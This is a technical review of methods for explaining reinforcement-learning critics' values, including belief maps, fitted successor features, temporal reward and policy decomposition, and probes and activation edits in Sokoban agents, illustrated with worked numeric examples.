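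The theorems undermine two common uses of attribution: finding a change that would improve the output, and checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature. But they limit only what an analyst can infer without knowing more about the model. An analyst who knew that the critic was a weighted sum could work out each weight from the feature's marginal score and its distance from its average. The theorems may not apply directly to the conditional scores in the coin and wall example, which ignore the separate weights and so don't appear to meet the condition of linearity. But the one-feature example needs only completeness, so it holds for conditional scores too. It is safer to change the feature and run the critic again, as Naderi and colleagues did with diamonds and pickaxes.

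### Different rewards, identical scores

Prediction scores depend only on the critic's outputs and how often the agent visits each state. Rewards and the events that bring them enter the calculation only through the value itself.

In the apple and gem example, the agent visits S and J once per episode, so the baseline is the average of 5.22 and 5.8, which is 5.51. The scores of S's features must sum to 5.22 − 5.51 = −0.29, whatever the features are. The expected rewards from the apple and the gem, 2.52 and 2.70, are positive and far larger, but most of them are in the baseline. In the second world, where J always leads to a chest worth 5.8, the outputs and visits are the same, so every feature of S has the same score as before, even though that world has no apples or gems.

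The linearity axiom offers a way to include the rewards. If the analyst had one value function for apples and another for gems, each feature's Shapley values for the two would add up to its Shapley value for the whole critic. Each feature of S would then have a separate score for each reward, and the scores would sum to −0.14 for the apple and −0.15 for the gem. But the analyst would first have to split the critic's value by reward, which the Shapley calculation doesn't do.

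## Can a map of expected future events be fitted to a finished critic?

Yau and colleagues train a belief map together with the value function to record which future events a value depends on. An analyst can also fit such a map after training by running the finished agent again. This later map can differ from one trained with the value function because it reflects what the agent does now rather than the experience that produced the value.

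### A second table with the same updates

For each state s and action a, the belief map H has a list of expected discounted visits to every pair of state and action, with the present step counting as 1. Whenever Q-learning changes an entry of Q, the algorithm makes a matching change to H:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γQ(s′,a\*) − Q(s,a) ]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η [ 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a\*) − H(s,a) ]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and 1(s,a) is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 elsewhere. The two updates are the same except that the Q update adds the reward, while the H update adds 1(s,a) to record the state and action where the reward arrived.

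Yau and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to V, so the two-episode example also illustrates the map. With η = 0.5, an apple worth 4 and then a gem worth 10 moved V(J) from 0 to 2 and then to 6. If the map counts each prize on arrival, J's entry for the apple goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, and its entry for the gem goes from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying the final entries by the rewards gives 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, the same as V(J). When the third episode moves V(S) to 2.7, S's entries become 0.1125 for the apple and 0.225 for the gem, which contribute 0.45 and 2.25 to that value.

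These entries estimate the true probabilities poorly, but they correctly explain the stored value because they weight each prize as the updates did.

### The consistency theorem

Let R be a table of the reward for each state and action. Yau and colleagues call a belief map consistent with Q if multiplying each of its entries by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the Q-value:

H(s,a) · R = Q(s,a) for every s and a

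Their Theorem 2 states that if H and Q both start at zero, they remain consistent after every update. The proof is by induction. At the start, both sides are 0. Now suppose that the two tables are consistent before an update. Multiplying the new list by R gives

(1 − η) H(s,a) · R + η [ 1(s,a) · R + γH(s′,a\*) · R ]

The first product is the old Q(s,a), the second is the reward r, and the third is Q(s′,a\*). The expression is therefore

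(1 − η) Q(s,a) + η [ r + γQ(s′,a\*) ]

which is the new Q(s,a). The printed proof leaves out γ in this last step. That is evidently a slip, since the update rule includes it, as does the paper's proof for double Q-learning, a variant with two Q-tables.

The theorem depends on three conditions, the first of which is the starting point. If V(J) had begun at 8, as in the earlier variant of the example, the map would account for only 6 of its final value of 8. Yau and colleagues say that a map with random initial entries converges to the true visit counts, but that the equality does not always hold before it converges.

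The reward must also be a fixed function of the state and action. If the map had only one entry for leaving J, whichever prize followed, that entry would be 0.75 after two updates. Multiplying it by the average reward of 5.8 gives 4.35, not 6. Giving each outcome its own state solves this. Yau and colleagues did so for blackjack, where the reward depends on the dealer's hidden cards. They added four states: bust after a hit, and a win, a draw or a loss after sticking.

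Finally, both Q and H must be tables. For deep Q-learning, Yau and colleagues train a second network to predict the expected visits, and they acknowledge that random initial weights break the first step of the proof. The induction step also fails, because the two networks have different weights and layers, so their outputs need not change in proportion. The second network can still learn good predictions, but those predictions may not add up to the first network's Q-values.

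### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tested the method on three standard tasks. In blackjack, they trained an agent for 500,000 episodes and examined a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7. The map for hitting showed that the agent would keep drawing until its total was high. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The researchers divided the positions, angles and speeds into 162 combinations so they could use a table. The Q-values recovered from the map matched the originals except for rounding errors. This confirms the code was correct, but it is not independent evidence for the explanations, because the theorem guarantees the match.

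The cartpole map covered a much wider range of states than the agent's actual path. Yau and colleagues suggest that, since the physics has no randomness, the spread arises because the agent sees only a coarse description of its position. Many slightly different situations look the same to the agent, so the map averages over what followed all of them.

In Taxi, the map showed several overlapping routes early in an episode that narrowed to one as the car approached its goal. Subtracting the map for one action from the map for another shows which future states depend on the choice. In one case, this showed that the second-best action would leave the car stuck where it was. The maps for deep Q-networks looked similar but fuzzier. All the Q-tables recovered in the paper come from tabular agents, so the evidence for the deep version is mainly visual.

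Yau and colleagues deliberately trained a blackjack agent badly, using a small, fixed replay buffer. They compared its belief map with forward simulation, which records what happens when the trained agent plays the real game. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the agent's belief map for hitting gave more weight to going bust than a well-trained agent's map did. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so these busts come from later draws. The inflated risk explains why the agent stopped drawing too early.

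Forward simulation gave different results because it uses the real odds of each card, not the hands in the buffer. It would also tend to hide the problem, since an agent that stops early seldom goes bust. The simulation is better for predicting how the agent will do, but the belief map is better for explaining its Q-values, because the mistaken odds helped produce them.

### Fitting the map after training

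Most finished agents have no belief map. An analyst who has the agent and a working environment can still estimate which rewards lie ahead, because the theorem about tied routes applies only to what can be learned from the values alone.

The analyst freezes the policy and the critic, so that neither changes, and chooses one feature φ for each kind of reward event. The next step is to run the policy from many starting states. These new runs, or rollouts, provide data for learning the successor features ψ with the TD rule that Murphy describes:

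ψ(s) ← ψ(s) + η [ φ(s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s) ]

The discount factor must be the one that the critic trained with. Multiplying each feature by its known reward wᵢ then gives a predicted value, and the residual is the difference between that and the critic's output:

e(s) = V(s) − Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ(s)

Choosing the features by hand avoids representational collapse, in which features learned by a network stop distinguishing between states. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) describes this problem and reports that a common remedy can make the agent worse at its task.

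*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) describes the closest published method. The researchers studied finished controllers for two tasks, choosing the quality of streamed video and setting the rate at which a computer sends data. The reward in each task is a weighted sum of three parts. For video, these are a reward for picture quality and penalties for changes in quality and for stalling. The researchers ran each controller on recorded network conditions and added up the discounted future amount of each part separately. They then trained a neural network to predict these totals from the state and action. Some runs began with an action the controller would not have chosen, so the neural network could also learn about alternatives.

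In one example, a controller faced two states with nearly the same recent history but chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. A method that scores input features highlighted the same ones in both states. The predicted totals showed a large stalling penalty ahead in the first state but not in the second.

Patel and colleagues tested their predictions against the returns on held-out recordings. Their errors were lower than those of two methods that simulate sampled futures when a prediction is requested. But they did not compare the sum of the parts with a critic's output. Their network converges to what the policy actually earns, so any error in the critic would appear only as a residual between that sum and the critic's output. They say the approach suits tasks with informative rewards at every step, and warn that rare rewards, as in mazes or chess, could make the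 estimates very noisy.

They also trained the explanation network jointly with the controller. Giving the explanations more weight made the controller worse without improving the predictions. They attribute this to the policy changing while the network was learning the policy's returns. A belief map in a separate table doesn't affect the policy, because the Q-learning update never uses it.

### The closed gem room

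In the example with S and J, a fitted map can be accurate about the future but wrong about the past. Suppose an engineer closes the gem room after training, so that J always leads to the apple. Nobody updates the critic, so it still gives S a value of 5.22.

New rollouts from S all end with the apple, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.60 at S. The middle column shows how much of the value came from each source in training, assuming that the agent had plenty of data:

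| Part of V(S) | Sources in training | Map fitted after the room closed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2.52 | 3.60 |
| Gem | 2.70 | 0 |
| Residual | 0 | 1.62 |
| Critic's output | 5.22 | 5.22 |

The fitted map correctly describes the rewards that S leads to now, but not how the critic arrived at 5.22. Before the room closed, 30% of episodes ended with the gem. Those episodes now end with an apple, so the map credits the apple with 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.08 too much. The residual of 1.62 therefore understates the gem's contribution by the same amount.

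A belief map from training would still show 2.52 and 2.70 if nobody had updated it since. If the training environment still exists, the analyst can also reopen the gem room and repeat the rollouts. The fitted map would then give the same two amounts and no residual.

Even that would not help with the badly trained blackjack agent, whose values came from an unrepresentative sample. In the earlier case with five apples and five gems in the training set, V(S) settled at 6.3, with 1.80 from apples and 4.50 from gems. Rollouts in the original environment would give 2.52 for apples and 2.70 for gems, leaving 1.08 unexplained. To recover the original split, the analyst would have to train the map on the old data instead of new rollouts.

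### What a residual can diagnose

If the features cover every reward, a residual too large to be sampling error means that the critic's output differs from the policy's expected discounted return in this environment. Sampling error can be large because returns can vary widely. With the gem room open, a rollout from S has a discounted return of either 3.6 or 9, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. An average over 100 rollouts therefore has a standard error of about 0.25, so a residual of 0.2 could easily be sampling error.

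Residuals can also show where an error enters. With the gem room closed, the residual is 5.8 − 4 = 1.8 at J and 1.62 at S. Since 1.62 = 0.9 × 1.8, the error at S comes from J, discounted by one step. In general, the Bellman error at s is e(s) − γE[e(s′)], which here is 0 at S and 1.8 at J. The analyst should therefore look for the problem in what happens after J.

The cause of the residual is harder to establish. Suppose the gem room is still open and the probabilities at J come from the actor's own choices. If the analyst always takes the actor's most probable action, instead of sampling as in training, every rollout ends with the apple and the residual at S is again 1.62. An initial value that training never fully replaced could leave the same residual, as could a shaping reward missing from the list of features.

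The explanation can be wrong about training even when the residual is zero. If the engineer closes the gem room and raises the apple's reward to 5.8, the fitted map attributes all 5.22 of the stored value to the apple, even though more than half of it came from gems.

For the same reason, the analyst shouldn't choose the weights wᵢ to make the residual small. If the apple is still worth 4, a fitted weight of 5.8 would remove the residual at both S and J, but only by assigning the apple a reward it has never produced.

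### Explaining choices by their expected consequences

Several other methods explain an agent's behavior by the events it is likely to cause. Most of them explain why the agent chose one action over another, such as going up instead of right, so they describe the difference between two futures rather than a state's whole value.

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) turns the alternative actions a user suggests into a second policy by adding a bonus to their Q-values. The bonus fades with distance from the current state. The method then simulates both policies and lists the consequences that differ, such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap".

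An analyst who has a simulator can use this method without access during training. Otherwise, someone must learn a model of the environment from data, and the classifiers that translate states into familiar terms can also learn while the agent explores. One drawback for tracing values is that the explanations follow only the most probable path. From S, that path ends with the apple, so the explanation would omit the gem, even though the gem accounts for more than half of the value. The researchers say one could build a full set of probabilities instead.

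*TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that answers users' questions with a language model, also runs a simulator after training. It rewrites the reward function's code so that each part of the reward has its own total, and it uses simulation to avoid retraining the agent.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, need even less access. They build a graph of states and transition probabilities by watching the agent, without using its reward function or network. The analyst proposes possible goals for the agent, and the graph shows how well the agent's behaviour fits them. This can suggest which events the agent is heading for, but not how much each event contributes to a critic's value.

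Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object that van der Waa and colleagues' explanations have no connection to the calculation behind the agent's preferences. In their own design, the network first predicts the expected discounted total of each feature that a person has chosen, such as future fuel use or a safe landing. A second part of the network then computes the Q-value from those predictions alone:

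Q(s,a) = C( ψ(s,a) )

C can be any learned function. To explain why action a scores higher than action b, the researchers apply integrated gradients along the path from ψ(s,b) to ψ(s,a), which divides the difference in Q exactly among the features. If there are many features, they show only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

The design has to be in place before training starts. Fitting C, the map of expected future events, to a finished critic would not have the same benefit, because the critic would still calculate its values without using C. In the closed gem room, an agent trained with this design would keep predicting gems until someone updated it, so the explanation would show the outdated expectation.

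Lin and colleagues found that their agents learned about as well as ordinary deep Q-networks in two control tasks and at least as well in a strategy game. When they checked the predictions against simulations, the errors were small by the end of training. The explanations exposed a flaw in a cartpole agent. Near the right edge of the track, the agent moved left, mainly to avoid the edge. In the mirror-image position, it also moved left, towards the edge, and the explanation showed that it was giving too much weight to the pole's angle. The researchers presume it had rarely been in that position during training.

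The method of Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also runs during training but leaves the agent's design unchanged. For each class of reward c, a separate network called an influence predictor learns from the agent's experience with the target

|r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

where U_c is the predictor's output and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The result is a measure of how strongly that kind of reward affects a state, and it differs from an expected-reward share in two ways. The absolute value removes the sign of penalties. The maximum means that each predictor assumes the agent will go after its particular reward. If the agent chooses between the apple and the gem at J, the apple predictor gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 at S and the gem predictor gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. Together they come to 12.6, although V(S) is only 5.22.

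In a grid-world test, the predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5 while the agent used 0.99, so distant rewards counted for far less in the explanations than in the agent's values. Choosing the action with the highest goal prediction minus penalty prediction matched the agent's action 72% of the time. Even so, in a study with 81 participants, 86% of those who saw the explanations predicted both test moves correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. Among participants who saw average Q-values, 67% predicted both correctly, which was not significantly different from the 86%.

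A second experiment, in Crafter, came closer to dividing the value itself. Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained the predictors with PPO, using the agent's discount factor. They added up the predictors for rewards and subtracted those for penalties. The total differed from the agent's value by an average of 3.13% over nine runs, all with one agent on one map. The diamond was worth 50 and every other achievement at most 1, so the total could match closely even if the predictors tracked the smaller rewards poorly.

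## Can a value be divided among particular future rewards?

A belief map adds up expected visits over the whole future, so it can show which events lie ahead but not when. Two newer methods split a value by time step. One gives each step's expected reward, and the other can also give the probability of each event at each step.

### One output for each future step

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a Q-value of 3.26 and flying down has one of 3.52. The two numbers are close, but the futures behind them are very different. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), replaces each number with a list of expected discounted rewards,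 one per step:

Up: (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26)

Down: (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81)

The chest's reward comes on the fifth step and is worth 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26 after discounting. The coins come one at a time from the second step on.

For a critic, TRD has N outputs for the next N steps and one more for everything after them:

xᵢ(s) = E[ γⁱ⁻¹ rᵢ ] for i = 1 to N

z(s) = E[ γᴺ rₙ₊₁ + γᴺ⁺¹ rₙ₊₂ + … ], with n = N

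V(s) = x₁(s) + x₂(s) + … + x_N(s) + z(s)

The last line holds because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the rewards depend on each other.

The network learns from single steps, as in ordinary TD learning. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, each output has its own target:

| Output | Target |
|---|---|
| x₁(s) | r |
| xᵢ(s), for i = 2 to N | γ xᵢ₋₁(s′) |
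| z(s) | γ [ x_N(s′) + z(s′) ] |

The loss is the mean squared difference between outputs and targets. A reward three steps away from s is two steps away from s′, so the targets are the outputs for s′ shifted by one place.

The targets add up to the usual TD target, r + γV(s′). So if the critic and the parts are tables that start at zero and learn from the same steps at the same rate, the parts add up to the critic's value after every update, as with a belief map.

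When Towers and colleagues trained the network with the ordinary loss on the sum of its outputs, the outputs did not converge to the expected reward at each step. That loss depends only on the sum, so it is the same for (0, 5.22) and (5.22, 0).

### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues took publicly available deep Q-networks for Atari games and trained a student network to replace each one, using the original as its teacher. The student learned from the teacher's stored experience for 1 million steps, then from its own play for 4 million. In addition to the TRD loss, a second term penalized the student for choosing different actions from the teacher. This term compares only action choices, so the student learned the sizes and times of rewards from the data rather than from the teacher's values.

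The researchers tried different values of N in three games. They expected longer lists to need more training but found no loss of performance. They used N = 40 for their explanations. A designer can also group several steps into one output. Six outputs of five steps each cover the same 30 steps as 30 separate outputs but show the timing less precisely.

For one run with N = 25, the final scores were slightly higher than the teachers':

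| Game | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The students had extra training, so the gains may have nothing to do with TRD. Training was about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. The students' Q-values ended up close to the teachers'.

In one Space Invaders frame, the student predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two appeared as sharp peaks, 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. In Seaquest, firing brought a reward sooner than waiting did, but the predicted rewards for the two actions soon became the same again. The researchers also made a separate saliency map for each future reward. In a Breakout frame, the ball mattered more for the next reward and the bricks for the reward 40 steps away. In a frame from late in an episode, the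 ball mattered more for the later reward instead, and the researchers could not explain why.

These agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. When the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, the expected reward at a step equals the probability of receiving a reward of 1. However, clipping removes differences in size, so a target worth 10 points and one worth 200 both count as 1.

Forty steps also cover only part of the value. The Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67. For an agent that earns rewards at a steady rate indefinitely, about two-thirds of the value would be in the final output, which TRD doesn't divide. To divide 90% of the value, the list would need about 230 steps.

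### Predicting events at each step

Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) can divide a value by both time and event (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*). It builds on fixed-horizon TD learning (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019, *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*), in which an agent keeps a separate value for the next step, the next two steps and so on. Each value bootstraps from the one with the next shorter horizon, never from itself, which avoids a common cause of divergence.

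Let o be any outcome of a step, such as the reward, or a 1 if a chosen event occurs and a 0 if not. Let F_h(s,a) be the expected discounted total of o over the first h steps, with F₀ = 0. After a step from s to s′, the update is

F_h(s,a) ← F_h(s,a) + η [ o + γF_h₋₁(s′,a′) − F_h(s,a) ]

where a′ is an action drawn from the policy under study. The expected outcome on step h alone is then

O_h(s,a) = [ F_h(s,a) − F_h₋₁(s,a) ] / γʰ⁻¹

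In the apple and gem example, the gem's total at S is 0 over one step and 0.27 over two. The probability of a gem on the second step is therefore (0.27 − 0) / 0.9 = 0.3.

Subtracting TPD's update for F_h₋₁ from its update for F_h cancels the outcome o and leaves the TRD update for step h. When the values are stored in a table, the two methods give the same division by time if they use the same data, next actions and learning rate and start at zero. TRD can learn the expected outcomes directly from another policy's data because it bootstraps each part. Methods that need whole recorded trajectories cannot, and Ruggeri and colleagues wrongly claim that no algorithm can.

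The researchers tested TPD on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each move uses a unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing. The reward is 10 for picking up the passenger, 20 for dropping them off, -1 for each move and -100 for running out of fuel. After training a near-optimal policy, they trained predictors for six events over 30 steps. Training the predictors took 5 million steps, ten times as many as training the policy.

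The predictions showed a threshold in the policy between 9 and 10 units of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger on step 4 or 5 and drop them off on step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and reach the passenger on step 18 or later.

Because the environment was small, Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the true probabilities and compare them with the predictions. The typical error below is the square root of their mean squared error:

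| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.022 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The typical errors are small, but most of these events are very unlikely on most steps, which keeps the average down. Individual predictions can still be badly wrong. An error of 0.17 in the probability of running out of fuel changes the expected reward on that step by 17, nearly as much as the reward for a successful trip. Most errors were underestimates, which the researchers attribute to starting every value at zero and carrying the shortfall from shorter horizons to longer ones.

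### Time, event and type of reward

Dividing a value by time step does not identify which event brings the reward. At S, the apple and the gem would both arrive on the second step, so TRD gives (0, 5.22) and does not separate them.

The same is true of probability and size. Suppose the expected reward on some step, before discounting, is 3. The agent may be certain to get a coin worth 3, or it may have a 30% chance of a jewel worth 10 and otherwise get nothing. TRD outputs the same number in both cases. TPD distinguishes the cases if the analyst has defined the coin and the jewel as separate events, because it then gives a probability of 1 for the coin or 0.3 for the jewel.

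Even correct probabilities for each step don't show how rewards at different steps depend on each other. If a reward of 1 has a probability of 0.5 on step 23 and again on step 24, the expected total is 1, but the agent might always get exactly one of the two rewards, or it might get both half the time and neither otherwise.

A third option is to divide a value by type of reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows that if a designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of components, the Q-value is the same weighted sum of component Q-values. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), van Seijen and co-authors introduced such a design in 2017 to speed up learning, and Juozapaitis and co-authors proposed it for explanation in 2019. *Explaining Reinforcement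 Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) displays the components as bars, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies in a strategy game.

Types and events can differ. In the taxi task, a normal move and a move blocked by traffic are separate events, but both incur the same movement cost. For S, the divisions are:

| Division | Result for V(S) = 5.22 |
|---|---|
| By time | 0 on the first step, 5.22 on the second |
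| By event | 2.52 from the apple, 2.70 from the gem |
| By type, if the designer counts both as prizes | 5.22 from prizes |
| By time and event | 2.52 from the apple and 2.70 from the gem, both on the second step |

An analyst can combine time and type too, as *TalkToAgent* does in its simulated runs.

If nobody has labelled the types of reward, an algorithm needs another rule for separating them. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method by Grimm and Singh that looks for parts of the reward an agent can obtain separately.

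A user study suggests that people find it hard to infer the type of reward from its timing. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four reward functions. They showed 100 people a plot and a written summary of an agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps, and asked them to identify the agent's goal. The answers were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 50.5% for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which was the only one with negative rewards. It averaged about 30% for the others.

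The low scores are partly due to presentation, since participants rated this explanation the hardest of the four to understand. Someone who knew the reward functions could have recognized the agent that earned 0.5 for each step it survived. But eating a dot and eating a ghost both earned a reward of 1, so a participant could tell those two goals apart only by the pattern of rewards.

### Why a matching sum is not enough

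An analyst who has retrained an agent with TRD can add up the parts and compare the total with the old critic's output. A mismatch shows that the two assign the state different values, but a match is much weaker evidence about the old critic because the parts come from new training, as does a map fitted to a finished critic.

Suppose the old critic learned that S leads to J, where the prizes are. An engineer then adds a chest worth 5.22 that the agent reaches on its first step from S, which ends the episode. J stays the same. A student that learns from new play in this environment gives:

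| State | Old critic | Student, first step | Student, second step | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5.22 | 5.22 | 0 | 5.22 |
| J | 5.80 | 5.80 | 0 | 5.80 |

The totals match in both states. But the old critic's value for S came from prizes two steps away, and no chest existed during its training. Checking more states would often reveal such a change, but here there are no others to check.

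Even if the environment had stayed the same, the match would be weak evidence of how the old critic calculated its value. The student would correctly predict the rewards ahead, but the old critic might output 5.22 because it recognizes the signpost at S, without calculating anything for the second step. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) claims that deep agents implicitly compute beliefs about the future when they predict their rewards. The proof that the parts sum to the value doesn't establish this, because it concerns the true expected rewards and not the workings of a network. TPD's accuracy figures show that the predictors describe the policy's future well, but not that the original Q-values depend on those predictions.

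The student does use the parts directly, adding them up to choose its actions. Designs that divide the reward by type can also work this way. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), the agent's Q-value is a weighted sum of component values, and changing a weight after training can change the agent's behaviour. An analyst can therefore test how much such an agent relies on a component by setting that component's weight to zero.

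An ordinary critic has no such weights, so the analyst has to change its input or its hidden activations. Suppose the old critic's training included some episodes in which the gem room was visibly empty, and its output at S is 5.22 when the gem is there. If 2.70 of this depends on the gem, showing the same critic an empty room should lower its output to 2.52. The student that expects the chest attributes nothing to the gem, so a fall of 2.70 would show that the student's parts don't describe the old critic. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test, arguing that repeated runs of a model can be more informative than attribution scores.

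Changing the input shows what the output depends on, but not whether the network represents the two prizes separately. To test that, an analyst would have to find hidden activations that appear to carry the gem's part of the value and remove their effect. If the network does represent the prizes separately, the old critic's output should fall by about 2.70 and still respond normally to changes in the apple, while random changes of the same size to other activations should not have this effect. Neither Towers and colleagues nor Ruggeri and colleagues ran such a test on the original agents.

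## Do a critic's hidden layers encode which outcome it expects?

A critic's output is the same for an apple and a gem with the same expected worth, but its hidden layers might represent them differently. Researchers have found representations of planned moves and upcoming targets in the hidden layers of several game-playing agents, and they could often change an agent's behaviour by editing these representations. It is much less clear whether the critics use this information, because the researchers measured how their edits affected actions, not values.

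### Room for more than one number

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, describe an agent whose last hidden layer has 256 units. Both the actor and the critic take their input from this layer. If h is the list of 256 activations, the critic's output is

V = w·h + b

where w is a list of 256 weights, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. There are 255 independent directions in which h can change without affecting V, so two states can have the same value and very different activations.

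The actor often needs to distinguish states that have the same value. In Yau and colleagues' example of tied routes, s₁ and s₂ both have a value of 2, but the best action is a₀ at s₁ and a₁ at s₂. A layer shared by the actor and critic therefore has to represent the two states differently.

For the same reason, finding an outcome in a shared layer doesn't show that the critic uses it. Suppose such a layer has three units. At S, unit a is 0.7, the probability of an apple, unit g is 0.3, the probability of a gem, and unit v is 5.22. Two critics could read this layer differently:

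| Critic's formula | Output at S | Output with g set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6a + 9g | 5.22 | 2.52 |
| v | 5.22 | 5.22 |

An analyst could read the gem's probability from g in either case, but only the first critic depends on it.

### Training and checking a probe

A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. To look for expected outcomes, an analyst would run the finished agent, record its activations in many states, and label each state with the reward that the episode later reached. With two possible rewards, the probe can be a logistic regression:

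p = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·h − c))

Training adjusts the weights u and the constant c until p is a good estimate of the probability that the episode ends with the gem. If chance decides what happens at J, no probe can predict the result of each visit to S, and the best estimate is 0.3 every time. The data therefore need to include other states, where the gem is more or less likely.

Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is common. A probe that always predicted "apple" at S would be right 70% of the time. Many researchers use the F1 score instead, which is high only if the probe identifies most cases of a class and produces few false positives.

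Even a high F1 score may come from the probe's own computation. A large enough probe can compute the outcome from activations that contain only the information needed to work it out, or it can memorize the training examples. To check for this, the analyst can use a control task, which assigns each state a random but fixed label and trains the same probe on those labels. If the probe learns them nearly as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones is little evidence that the layers encode the outcome. The analyst can also train the probe on activations from a copy of the network with random weights.

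The outcome may also be readable from the input. If the gem is visible in the frame, any layer that preserves the picture will contain that information. A probe trained on the input itself shows how much of the hidden-layer probe's score this accounts for.

The analyst also has to separate the expected outcome from the expected amount of reward. If episodes that end with a gem tend to start from states with higher values, a probe can predict gems from the value alone. Comparing states of equal value avoids this. For example, a state one step from a certain apple has a value of 4, and so does a state one step from a 40% chance of a gem and a 60% chance of nothing. A probe that uses only the value can't distinguish these two states.

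None of these checks rules out the possibility that only the actor uses the information. To rule that out, the analyst has to edit the activations along the probe's direction and compare the effect on the value with that of random edits. In the last hidden layer, the effect can be calculated directly, since adding k times the probe's direction u to the activations h changes the value V by k × w·u, where w is the value head's weight vector.

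### Planned routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent Sokoban agent, whose hidden activations carry over from one step to the next. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels at every square of an 8 × 8 grid, and updates them three times before each move. In this type of agent, the recurrent layers feed both the actor and the critic.

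The researchers used the agent's later actions as labels to train probes to predict whether it would push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Each probe chose among five answers (four directions and "never") using only the 32 activations at that square, so it had just 160 parameters. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent itself would next enter the square. Both kinds did far better than probes trained on the input.

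That comparison has a weakness, because the simplest baseline probe saw only one square of the input, while the activations at a square can combine information from the whole grid. Bush and colleagues have better evidence that the network computes the routes. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' scores rose during those updates even though the frame stayed the same.

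They then edited the activations in specially designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" on the short route and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits of similar size from random probes:

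| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on a similar agent, using about 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change to the activations that raised the probe's score to a chosen level. The last column shows how often the edit changed the agent's action as intended:

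| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The success rate for box directions rises to 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when at least one of the three alternative directions works. This criterion is reasonable because the agent often did not follow edits that would have trapped a box. The agent-direction edits were much less effective than in Bush and colleagues' levels, which all had a second route.

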